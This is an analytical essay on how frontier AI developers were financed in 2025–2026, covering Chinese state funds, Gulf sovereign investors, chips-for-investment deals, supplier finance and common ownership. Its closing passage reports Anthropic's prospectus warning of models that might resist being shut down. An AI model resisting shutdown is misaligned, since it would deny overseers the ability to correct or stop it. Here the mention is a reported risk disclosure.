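DeepSeek still has far less money than Anthropic or OpenAI, each of which has raised more than $100 billion. But more money might not help it catch up. An analyst at the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that DeepSeek had no reason to match its American competitors' computing budgets while export controls kept it from buying the best American chips, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026). In the counterfactual product, the controls lower *p*, the progress that an extra dollar buys.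 But *p* stays above zero, because DeepSeek can build data centres with Huawei chips, and Washington has eased some of its limits on Nvidia's sales to China.

### State funds and the stock market

China's government contributed around $150 million, or 2% of the total, to DeepSeek's first round through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The fund bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights. The other outside investors, including Tencent, which invested much more, had to join a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The state's investment looks more like a way to gain oversight than an attempt to replace missing American money.

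State money was more important to Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. In March 2025, two months after Washington put it on an export blacklist, Z.ai raised money from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. City governments often want a company to open offices and hire locally in return, which a foreign venture capital firm would be unlikely to ask for.

Z.ai and MiniMax each raised somewhat more than half a billion dollars by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A listing lets a developer's earlier backers cash out, which makes the next start-up easier to fund. But the new investors can sell whenever they like, so their money is less dependable than a committed owner's. When DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September 2026, the share prices of both companies fell, which made it more expensive for them to raise capital. The release made capital cheaper for DeepSeek,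 which was attracting investors easily at the time.

The Hong Kong market is also open to Americans. The rule's exception for publicly traded shares lets an American fund buy MiniMax shares on the exchange, though the same fund might have broken the rule by investing before MiniMax listed. Most such purchases are from other shareholders, so they help MiniMax only indirectly, by supporting its share price. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider whether exceptions for passive investors let American money support Chinese technology with military uses.

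### Withheld expertise or replaced money?

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the proposal would stop adversaries from using American investment "to develop critical technologies that threaten U.S. national security" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". Supporters can defend the rule even if China has plenty of money, because an American firm's advice and contacts may be harder for Chinese investors to replace than its cash.

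That defence is strongest for young companies. A developer that has used 10²⁵ operations in training has already spent many millions of dollars, hired its researchers and found investors, so it has the least to learn from a venture capitalist. The current threshold mostly applies to companies that have outgrown the benefits Treasury is worried about. The proposed ban would cover companies from the start, which is a better reason for dropping the threshold than the difficulty of measuring capability. But it would also cover thousands of companies that will never be near the frontier, including makers of shop assistants and toy robots.

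Critics of limits on American investment in Chinese AI argue that others will supply whatever Americans withhold. The Congressional Research Service reported that some American business groups support the current rule's narrow approach but worry that foreign companies will take their place in China. DeepSeek's funding supports the critics' argument about money. It is weaker evidence that others would replace American expertise, because DeepSeek refused outside investors when it was young and advice would have been most useful.

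A ban also reduces what the United States learns about Chinese AI developers. Under the current rule, an investor who reports a deal has to describe the Chinese company and its technology to Treasury. If the proposal becomes final, there will be no reportable AI deals, so Treasury will stop receiving these reports about AI. They would be useful because Chinese developers can be very secretive. DeepSeek never announced its first funding round, and the best public evidence of its price came from a luggage maker, which disclosed that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek.

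The loss of influence over Chinese developers is easier to exaggerate. DeepSeek gave its private backers no votes, so an American investor on the same terms could not have pressed it to test its models for longer or keep them from the military. American shareholders might have had more say at a start-up that badly needed their money, but there is little sign that they used such influence to make Chinese developers more careful. They might even have pushed developers to release products faster. Liang told investors before DeepSeek's first funding round that he puts basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit, which many venture capital firms would have found hard to accept.

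Some of the money that Americans can't invest in China will go to American developers, who can buy better chips with it. If Chinese investors also replace the lost American money, developers in both countries will have more money than they would have had without the ban. The effect is likely to be slight, because 200 deals a year, most of them probably small, would add up to little next to what Anthropic alone has raised. But the extra money would still speed up the race, and the ban would widen the American lead only if losing American investors' advice and contacts slowed Chinese developers by more than the extra Chinese money sped them up.

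## Gulf state funds in American developers

While the US government was restricting American investment in Chinese AI, it was asking the oil-rich Gulf states to invest more in the United States. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia now own shares in the leading American developers. The governments behind these funds want advanced chips and data centres, which American export rules made hard to get until 2025. None of these countries has a leading AI model to protect, as Microsoft or Google might.

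### Who owns what

The most active of these investors is MGX, which the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists MGX as a shareholder in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi state's AI company, Humain, has invested in xAI.

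| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | October 2024 ($6.6 billion round), 2025 ($40 billion), March 2026 ($122 billion) | February 2026 ($30 billion), May 2026 ($65 billion) | December 2024 ($6 billion), January 2026 ($20 billion) |
| QIA (Qatar) | None listed | September 2025 ($13 billion) | December 2024 ($6 billion), January 2026 ($20 billion) |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | None listed | None listed | Early 2026 ($3 billion from Humain itself) |

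Except for Humain's $3 billion, the sums are totals for whole rounds, because the funds rarely publish how much they contributed. MGX was one of several investors that led the February and March 2026 rounds, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. It has also bought OpenAI shares in secondary sales, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026).

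*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) put MGX's gain on its Anthropic shares at $20 billion when the company listed at about $1.5 trillion. If MGX had paid no more than $10 billion for the shares, it owned between 1% and 2% of Anthropic. None of the three developers has announced a director from a Gulf fund, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority that could outvote MGX on any general vote.

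Some of the money in MGX's $49 billion fund comes from institutions in Asia, Europe and North America rather than from Abu Dhabi. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, described this outside investment as a first for the emirate. Some of those institutions might have invested in AI developers without MGX, in which case MGX only changed who chose the shares.

### The memo

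When FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic refused Saudi money, citing national security. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, did buy about $500 million of the shares, though none of that money went to Anthropic.

On July 20, 2025, Dario Amodei told his staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would now seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quoted his estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and his view that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without it. $100 billion was about ten times what Anthropic spent in 2025.

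Amodei had argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. In the memo he still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because a government with such a cluster on its territory might seize it or use it to gain military power. A shareholder with no control over the chips or the models could do neither, so Amodei proposed to accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", as quoted in The American Bazaar.

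Amodei admitted that the investment would make dictators richer, but wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* cited this as proof that Anthropic's leaders had given up their principles. The charge is fair about the earlier refusal, because the Gulf governments had not changed since. Amodei argued that the competition had changed, because other developers were willing to take Gulf money and train their models there. He thought Anthropic would fall behind if it alone refused both.

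This resembles the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company wants to do whatever the others do. Amodei wrote that he had wanted the whole industry to hold back but had failed to make that happen. But by changing course, Anthropic also made it harder for the next developer to refuse.

His distinction between money and chips is useful but imperfect. Money from a share sale pays for computing that Anthropic controls, wherever its investors live. But investors can spend their profits as they choose, and at the common estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt of AI data centre, MGX's $20 billion gain would pay for 0.4 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. The gain probably matters little, though. The emirate's funds manage more than a trillion dollars, so export licences have limited its data centres much more than money has.

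### Influence without votes

A developer that expects to need another few billion dollars next year has a reason to keep its current investors happy. Its executives may drop a public criticism, or agree to a data centre they would otherwise have refused, even if no investor asks them to. Amodei raised this objection himself in the memo, where he worried that the prospect of future rounds would give Gulf investors some soft power, and that the largest sums might come only with other conditions. He proposed finding out how much money Anthropic could get without those conditions, and holding firm if investors asked for more.

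The danger is greater with MGX than with an ordinary fund because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs G42, which wants to import as many American chips as it can. In 2025 Anthropic was arguing for strict limits on chip exports, and The National noted that this had annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft. So Anthropic took money from an investor whose chairman stood to lose from its lobbying. In January 2026, after QIA had invested and shortly before MGX did, Amodei was still publicly attacking the sale of advanced chips to China. This suggests that taking Gulf money had not stopped him from speaking out about China. But it is weak evidence about the Gulf, where influence would mostly lead Anthropic to withhold objections.

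Gulf funds' leverage over Anthropic has probably shrunk, because the company now has enough cash to refuse a demand from any one fund. The risk was highest in 2025, when Amodei wrote the memo and Anthropic's next few funding rounds were uncertain.

Anthropic also turned out to need less Gulf money than Amodei expected. MGX plans to invest around $10 billion a year in total, according to NDTV, which is roughly what Anthropic was spending on computing every quarter by late 2026. Anthropic's next funding round had a reported target of $10 billion in January 2026 and closed at $30 billion in February, so if MGX had stayed out, other investors would probably have bought most of the shares it bought. Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, but it weakens the case for the compromise.

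Singapore's state fund GIC is one alternative to Gulf funds. It invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three rounds in less than a year, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. GIC said it had also helped with computing infrastructure, introduced Anthropic's managers to business leaders and supported the company's expansion abroad. State funds outside the Gulf can therefore offer non-financial help too, though this help also gives GIC more contact with Anthropic than a purely financial investor would have.

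### Would the money have gone to rivals?

Supporters of taking Gulf money can argue that a fund Anthropic turns away will invest in a less careful developer. This fear was realistic, because MGX had already invested in OpenAI and xAI when Amodei wrote his memo. But MGX kept funding the others after Anthropic accepted its money, and it took part in rounds at all three developers in the first three months of 2026. MGX has a limited budget, but diverting some of it to Anthropic hurts a rival only if that rival is struggling to raise money, and neither OpenAI nor xAI was in early 2026.

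The argument is stronger when applied to the kind of influence that comes with the money. If Gulf funds are going to own part of some frontier developer, a safety-minded investor might prefer one whose voting rules keep the funds out of decisions. But MGX owns shares in all three developers, and Anthropic's rules keep it out of decisions only at Anthropic.

### Chips in return for investment

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could buy. American officials feared that chips in the Gulf might reach China or serve Chinese companies. The Emirati AI company G42 had already cut ties with Chinese suppliers to reassure American officials before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

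The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, while the president was touring the Gulf. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president announced a five-gigawatt AI campus, which would be one of the largest in the world. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. OpenAI, Oracle and others planned to build a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus, called Stargate UAE, and to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to sell Humain 18,000 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

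The American and Emirati governments made the exchange of chips for investment explicit. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In March they had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The chips were slow to arrive. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had issued the first licences under the agreement, for several billion dollars' worth of chips, once the Emirates had made firm plans to invest a matching amount. The licences covered American companies but not G42.

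G42 and Humain got their approvals in November, when the department allowed each of them to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement. That same week, the Saudi crown prince visited Washington and raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

Investment was exchanged for chips, but most of it went into data centres in the United States. There is no good evidence that buying shares in OpenAI or Anthropic earned anyone a licence. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, before Trump was elected, and invested in Anthropic only after G42 got its chips. The shares may have helped indirectly, by giving American companies a reason to speak up for the Emirates in Washington.

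A different deal attracted more suspicion. In May 2025, two weeks before the chip agreement, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family announced that MGX would use the company's digital dollars to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. The New York Times investigated both deals and reported no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. The White House denied any connection.

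xAI's relationship with Saudi Arabia is the closest to what Amodei wanted to avoid. In November 2025 xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, with xAI as the customer. Humain bought its $3 billion of xAI shares within the next three months. xAI's investor is therefore also its landlord, and could put pressure on it through the supply of computing even with no votes at all.

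Chips in the Gulf are also exposed to attack. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model how states compete over AI. In their model, a country short of electricity or water at home can keep growing by using resources abroad, but an opponent can respond by damaging those resources. They cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. Their model is a diagram of causes with no estimates of how strong each one is, so it can't be used to judge whether cheap Gulf power is worth the risk.

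### Stargate and the announcements that followed

The same model predicts that when one state builds up its AI, a rival will invest more in its own. Stargate looks like a good test. On January 21, 2025, Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle, joined by Trump, announced $500 billion of data centres for OpenAI over four years, with $100 billion to start immediately. The first funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. Within seven weeks, France, the European Union and China had announced very large plans of their own.

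| Announcement | Date in 2025 | Headline sum | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national AI fund | January 17 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | The fund itself, four days before Stargate |
| Bank of China's support for AI companies | January 23 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Unclear |
| French data-centre investments | February 9 | €109 billion | Talks with individual investors |
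| The EU's InvestAI | February 11 | €200 billion | A programme of public AI computing centres |
| China's state venture fund | March 6 | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | A 2024 government plan to expand venture capital |

France is the clearest example of a country responding to Stargate. President Macron called the €109 billion his country's equivalent of Stargate. But the United Arab Emirates had promised €30 billion to €50 billion of that money (28% to 46%), and an Emirati fund, MGX, was also helping to pay for the American project. The National reported that MGX has since joined Nvidia and French companies in planning one of Europe's largest AI campuses in France.

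InvestAI was partly a response to Stargate and partly a new name for a larger version of existing plans. The European Commission had chosen the first seven sites for its AI computing centres in December 2024, before Stargate. InvestAI increased the scale, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private companies had already pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion total through a separate initiative. Stargate may well explain why the total was so large, but it can't explain the date, because Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the plan at an AI summit in Paris that France had been organising for months.

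China's venture fund is the weakest case. Officials announced it at the annual session of parliament, when they usually present such plans, and it also covers quantum technology and hydrogen energy. The government had been trying to revive venture capital since 2024, after private and foreign investors pulled back. DeepSeek's release of R1 the day before the Stargate announcement also gave Beijing and Brussels a reason to think that more money might produce a competitor to the American developers. The Bank of China's plan came two days after Stargate, which suggests a link, but a state bank is unlikely to have drawn up a trillion-yuan programme that quickly.

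Even the French response had little to do with MGX in particular. SoftBank was to lead the financing of Stargate, and the partners would probably have announced the same $500 billion if MGX had declined. The project also predated its announcement. The Information reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, and work on Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, began that summer.

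### How much of it was spent

The day after the announcement, Musk claimed that Stargate's backers didn't have the money. Altman denied it, but the venture started slowly. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had yet to complete a deal for a data centre, and that its goal for the year had shrunk to one small site in Ohio. The Abilene site was going ahead under separate arrangements. The developer Crusoe and its partners had raised about $15 billion for the buildings, and the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend around $40 billion on chips. Those sums come to about 11% of the $500 billion, and most of the money was borrowed or came from companies other than the four founding funders.

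By September 2025 OpenAI counted Abilene and five new sites as part of Stargate, and said they would bring planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. It is hard to say how much of that has been spent, because Oracle, SoftBank and their lenders each pay for different parts, and some of the sites would have been built anyway under another name.

The responses had produced even less by the end of 2025. The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories but had not formally invited bids. China launched its venture fund on December 26 with 100 billion yuan from the central government, a tenth of the announced total, and expected local governments and private investors to supply the rest. The state money that clearly reached a frontier developer came from China's smaller AI fund, which put about 1 billion of its 60 billion yuan into DeepSeek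 in 2026. Beijing had registered that fund before Trump announced Stargate.

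## Suppliers, shared backers and the contest for capital in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's partners in Stargate planned to spend much of their money on Nvidia chips, and in September 2025 Nvidia offered to provide some of that money by investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Other chipmakers soon made their own deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. By November 2026 both developers were getting much of their money from companies that sell them computing power, and often from the same companies.

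### How a supplier finances its customer

A purchase of this kind usually goes through four steps:

1. A chipmaker buys new shares in a developer.
2. The developer signs a contract to rent computing from a cloud provider.
3. The cloud provider buys the chipmaker's products, often with loans that the contract helps it obtain.
4. The chipmaker makes a profit on the sale, which it can invest in the same developer or another one.

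The route is shorter when the investor is a cloud provider, because the developer rents directly from its own shareholder.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. Under the 2025 plan, Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion per gigawatt and received $3.50 in sales for each dollar invested. OpenAI and its partners would still have had to find at least $40 billion per gigawatt elsewhere.

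Nvidia gets shares for the money it invests in OpenAI, though critics call such deals circular and compare them to a hidden discount. If the shares are worth what Nvidia pays, OpenAI could sell them to someone else and buy the same chips with the proceeds. Nvidia's investment therefore helps OpenAI buy more chips only if Nvidia pays more than other investors would, or buys when they won't. Nvidia has a reason to do both, because it also profits from the chips.

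In October 2025, AMD, a smaller chipmaker, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages, as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. It can then sell the shares to help pay for the chips.

### Announced sums and paid sums

Nvidia never invested the $100 billion. It had signed only a letter of intent, and in November 2025 it warned shareholders that a final agreement might not follow. Huang later said the sum had never been a commitment. Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), along with a deal for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

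| Investor and developer | Announced | Paid or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Nothing under this plan |
| Nvidia and Microsoft in Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion | An undisclosed part by February 2026 |
| Nvidia in OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion | Committed when the round closed in March |
| Amazon in OpenAI, February 2026 | $50 billion | $15 billion at first, $35 billion on conditions |
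| Six suppliers in Anthropic, November 2026 | $26 billion | Sold alongside Anthropic's public offering |

The later $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. The round closed at $122 billion, so only $87 billion of it did not depend on that condition. OpenAI has since put off its listing until 2027, and Amazon has probably not paid the $35 billion. The condition gives OpenAI a strong reason to go public, or to claim AGI early. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reported that, in return for the investment, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing based on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft, which had stayed out of the first $110 billion, joined before the round closed but did not disclose how much it invested.

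In November 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them. Three weeks earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had left Microsoft free to pursue AGI with other partners. Anthropic said that its $30 billion funding round in February 2026 included part of Microsoft and Nvidia's investment, but did not say how much.

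Anthropic's purchases have grown since then. By October 2026 it had committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Subtracting the published figures for the other three leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft, 50% more than in the original deal, if the figures are comparable.

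### Extra chips or a better place in the queue

Supplier finance adds computing power only if it leads to chips or data centres that would not otherwise exist. That rarely happens within a few months, because Nvidia relies on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, and on a few makers of high-speed memory, all of which need a year or more to add capacity.

Suppose Nvidia can sell all the chips it makes next year, enough to fill 20 gigawatts of data centres, and an investment helps OpenAI buy one more gigawatt of them. The total is still 20, so other buyers get one gigawatt less. If that gigawatt would have gone to an equally skilled competitor, the rival response *r* is about −1, and the investment changes the direction of AI but not its pace. If it would have gone to banks and retailers, no competitor loses chips and the field speeds up.

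Over several years, investment can increase the supply of chips and power. Companies want to see customers before they build a chip factory or a power station, and a developer with billions in the bank is a more credible customer. TSMC was one of the six suppliers that bought Anthropic shares in November 2026. The purchase suggests that TSMC expects demand to last, which is its main condition for expanding.

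Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI are closer to a transfer between competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for the use of Nvidia chips, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). SpaceXAI develops Grok, a competitor to Claude, and can't train it on chips it has rented out. It evidently expects to earn more from the rent than from using the chips for Grok. SpaceXAI is behaving a little like the laggard who drops out in the race models, though it could use the rent to buy more chips and return.

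Supplier finance speeds up the AI race in good years, but it could also slow the race abruptly in a bad one. Huang's resignation worried investors partly because Nvidia had become so important in financing other AI companies (Weinberg, *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*). If Nvidia's sales fall, it will have less to invest just as its customers find it hardest to raise money elsewhere. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, with share prices falling, debts becoming harder to repay and promised revenue never arriving (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*).

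### Backers of several developers

In October 2024, as OpenAI was closing a $6.6 billion funding round, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the company had asked investors not to back certain rivals. Reuters named Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Glean and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. According to TechCrunch, Altman later denied under oath that OpenAI had imposed a general ban, but said that investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor.

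OpenAI and Anthropic share many investors. The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* lists MGX, Coatue, Sequoia Capital, Temasek, Fidelity, Blackstone and funds affiliated with BlackRock among the investors in OpenAI's March 2026 round. Anthropic had named the same seven as investors in its round the month before. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also backed both companies.

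An investor who can't tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI will win has a reason to invest in both. Investing in Anthropic then reduces what it puts into OpenAI only if it runs short of cash or reaches the limit of what it is willing to invest in AI.

Shared backers who have seen both companies' plans may also pass on information, either by accident or by advising one developer with the other's results in mind. OpenAI's narrower rule would deal with this problem without keeping any money from its rivals.

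### What shared ownership could change

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors own shares in competing companies. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other, and loses if both spend heavily trying to win each other's customers, so that investor would prefer the two to compete less.

O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, worked out how much a company that serves its shareholders would care about a rival's profit. For company A and its rival B, adding up over all of A's shareholders:

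*λ* = Σ (control of A × share of B) / Σ (control of A × share of A)

A ignores B's profit when *λ* = 0 and weighs it equally with its own when *λ* = 1, as if the two had merged.

In an invented example, a founder owns 20% of A and none of B, and a fund owns 10% of each. Small shareholders with no influence own the rest of A. If the founder and the fund control A in proportion to their shares, *λ* is 0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.2, so A values a dollar of B's profit at 20 cents. If the fund has no votes or other influence, *λ* is zero.

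In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, this would lower enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. If two developers cared only about profit, a *λ* of 0.2 for each would reduce enmity from 1 to 0.8. With public capabilities and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster would fall from 42% to 35%. In theory, common backers could therefore make a race somewhat safer even if they never thought about safety.

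The evidence from other industries is disputed. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared shareholders had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) reanalysed the industry and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, not to who owned them.

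Drug development is a closer comparison, because it is also a race to invent something. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Li, Liu and Taylor studied drug start-ups that shared a venture capital investor. When one start-up made progress, the investor tended to hold back the other's competing projects and withhold funding from it. This saved the cost of duplicate research but left fewer teams in the race.

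Shared ownership can also speed up research. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, showed that companies with common owners may spend more on research if rivals can easily copy what they learn. Part of the benefit of that research goes to competitors, but an investor who owns shares in all the companies still gains from it. This may apply to AI developers, since they learn a lot from each other.

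The shared backers of OpenAI and Anthropic have little control over either company. Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its for-profit company. MGX, which owns perhaps 1% or 2% of Anthropic, can't make it compete less hard with OpenAI. The drug investors in the study by Li and his co-authors could slow down a start-up by refusing to fund it, but an AI developer that loses one of its dozens of backers can usually find another.

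A director could have more influence than a small shareholder. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior BlackRock executive, joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, a year before funds affiliated with BlackRock invested in Anthropic. As a director, he owes his duty to OpenAI and has only one vote, but he hears plans that an ordinary investor in both companies would not hear.

The largest shared backers don't fit the theory well, because they are also suppliers. Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.5% of OpenAI at the March valuation. Suppose OpenAI spends an extra $10 billion on Nvidia's chips to keep up with Anthropic, and gains nothing because Anthropic does the same. Nvidia loses about $350 million as a shareholder in OpenAI, but at a gross margin of 70% it makes $7 billion on the chips. It makes another $7 billion from Anthropic. An investor in this position wants both developers to survive and to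 keep racing.

### The contest for capital in autumn 2026

Altman had ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, so the company looked for private money while Anthropic prepared its public offering. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. By the end of September, OpenAI was aiming to raise about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more.

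In October, OpenAI met sovereign wealth funds and other long-term investors in the same week that Anthropic held an investor day, The Straits Times reported. One person familiar with the talks said OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic published its accounts, which would let investors compare the two companies. They count revenue differently. OpenAI subtracts its partners' share, and it accused Anthropic of inflating its figures by counting the full value of sales made through cloud providers. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice.

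OpenAI raised less than it had wanted. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says that investors wired about $11 billion on November 6 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow. OpenAI then had trouble finding the rest and gave investors more time to decide, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*. Investors questioned why OpenAI should be worth nearly as much as Anthropic when OpenAI was losing much more money.

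Anthropic's offering grew while OpenAI's round shrank. The banks running the sale used an option to buy extra shares, which raised the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The extra shares were newly issued, so the $12.2 billion went to Anthropic. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Investors put in about $119.5 billion altogether, nearly 11 times what OpenAI had received two weeks earlier.

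The share price was less steady. It opened at $111.50 on November 19, above the offering price of $83, but fell to about $88 by the next day. On November 30 it was back up to $99.

| In late November 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | About $1.8 trillion, counting all shares it may have to issue |
| Raised in November | About $11 billion | About $119.5 billion, including sales by earlier owners |
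| Latest quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Reported future spending commitments | More than $665 billion (July) | $895.4 billion |

It is unclear whether Anthropic drew money away from OpenAI. Analysts told Weinberg that the size of Anthropic's offering might make it harder for OpenAI and others to go public. But OpenAI had already cut its price before Anthropic's shares began trading, and its losses gave investors a reason to hesitate regardless of Anthropic. The whole market was also falling. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.3% the day after Anthropic's debut.

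If OpenAI never raises more than the $11 billion, it will be $19 billion short of its original target. The missing $19 billion would have covered about four months of operating losses at the latest rate, and a longer period of cash spending, because those losses include shares given to staff, which use no cash. OpenAI also has what remains of the $122 billion round, so it is unlikely to have to cut its training soon. Anthropic already held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so a few billion more would probably not speed up its progress much. Moving money from OpenAI to Anthropic at that point would, if anything, have slowed the field slightly.

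### Does the money make slowing down costlier?

A developer that raises money to buy computing power years in advance has to keep earning enough to pay for it. Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave at little or no notice, but Anthropic can't leave its suppliers as easily.

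Estimates of what Anthropic owes range from $417 billion to the $895.4 billion in the table, depending on whether they include chip leases and contracts it could still cancel. In an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

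Such contracts make a pause more expensive because the developer saves little by pausing. If Anthropic stopped using SpaceXAI's chips for six weeks, it would still owe about $4.3 billion in rent at the full monthly rate, whereas a developer that rented its chips by the day could stop paying. But Anthropic could use the chips for customers or safety research while it postponed a training run.

Lost sales are probably the larger cost. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported, and freely downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that released nothing for six months would be selling an old model against newer and cheaper competitors. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors.

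Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down. David Hsu, who studied what founders give up to get a well-known investor, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The warnings may protect Anthropic if it slows down, because shareholders will find it harder to claim that nobody told them it might.

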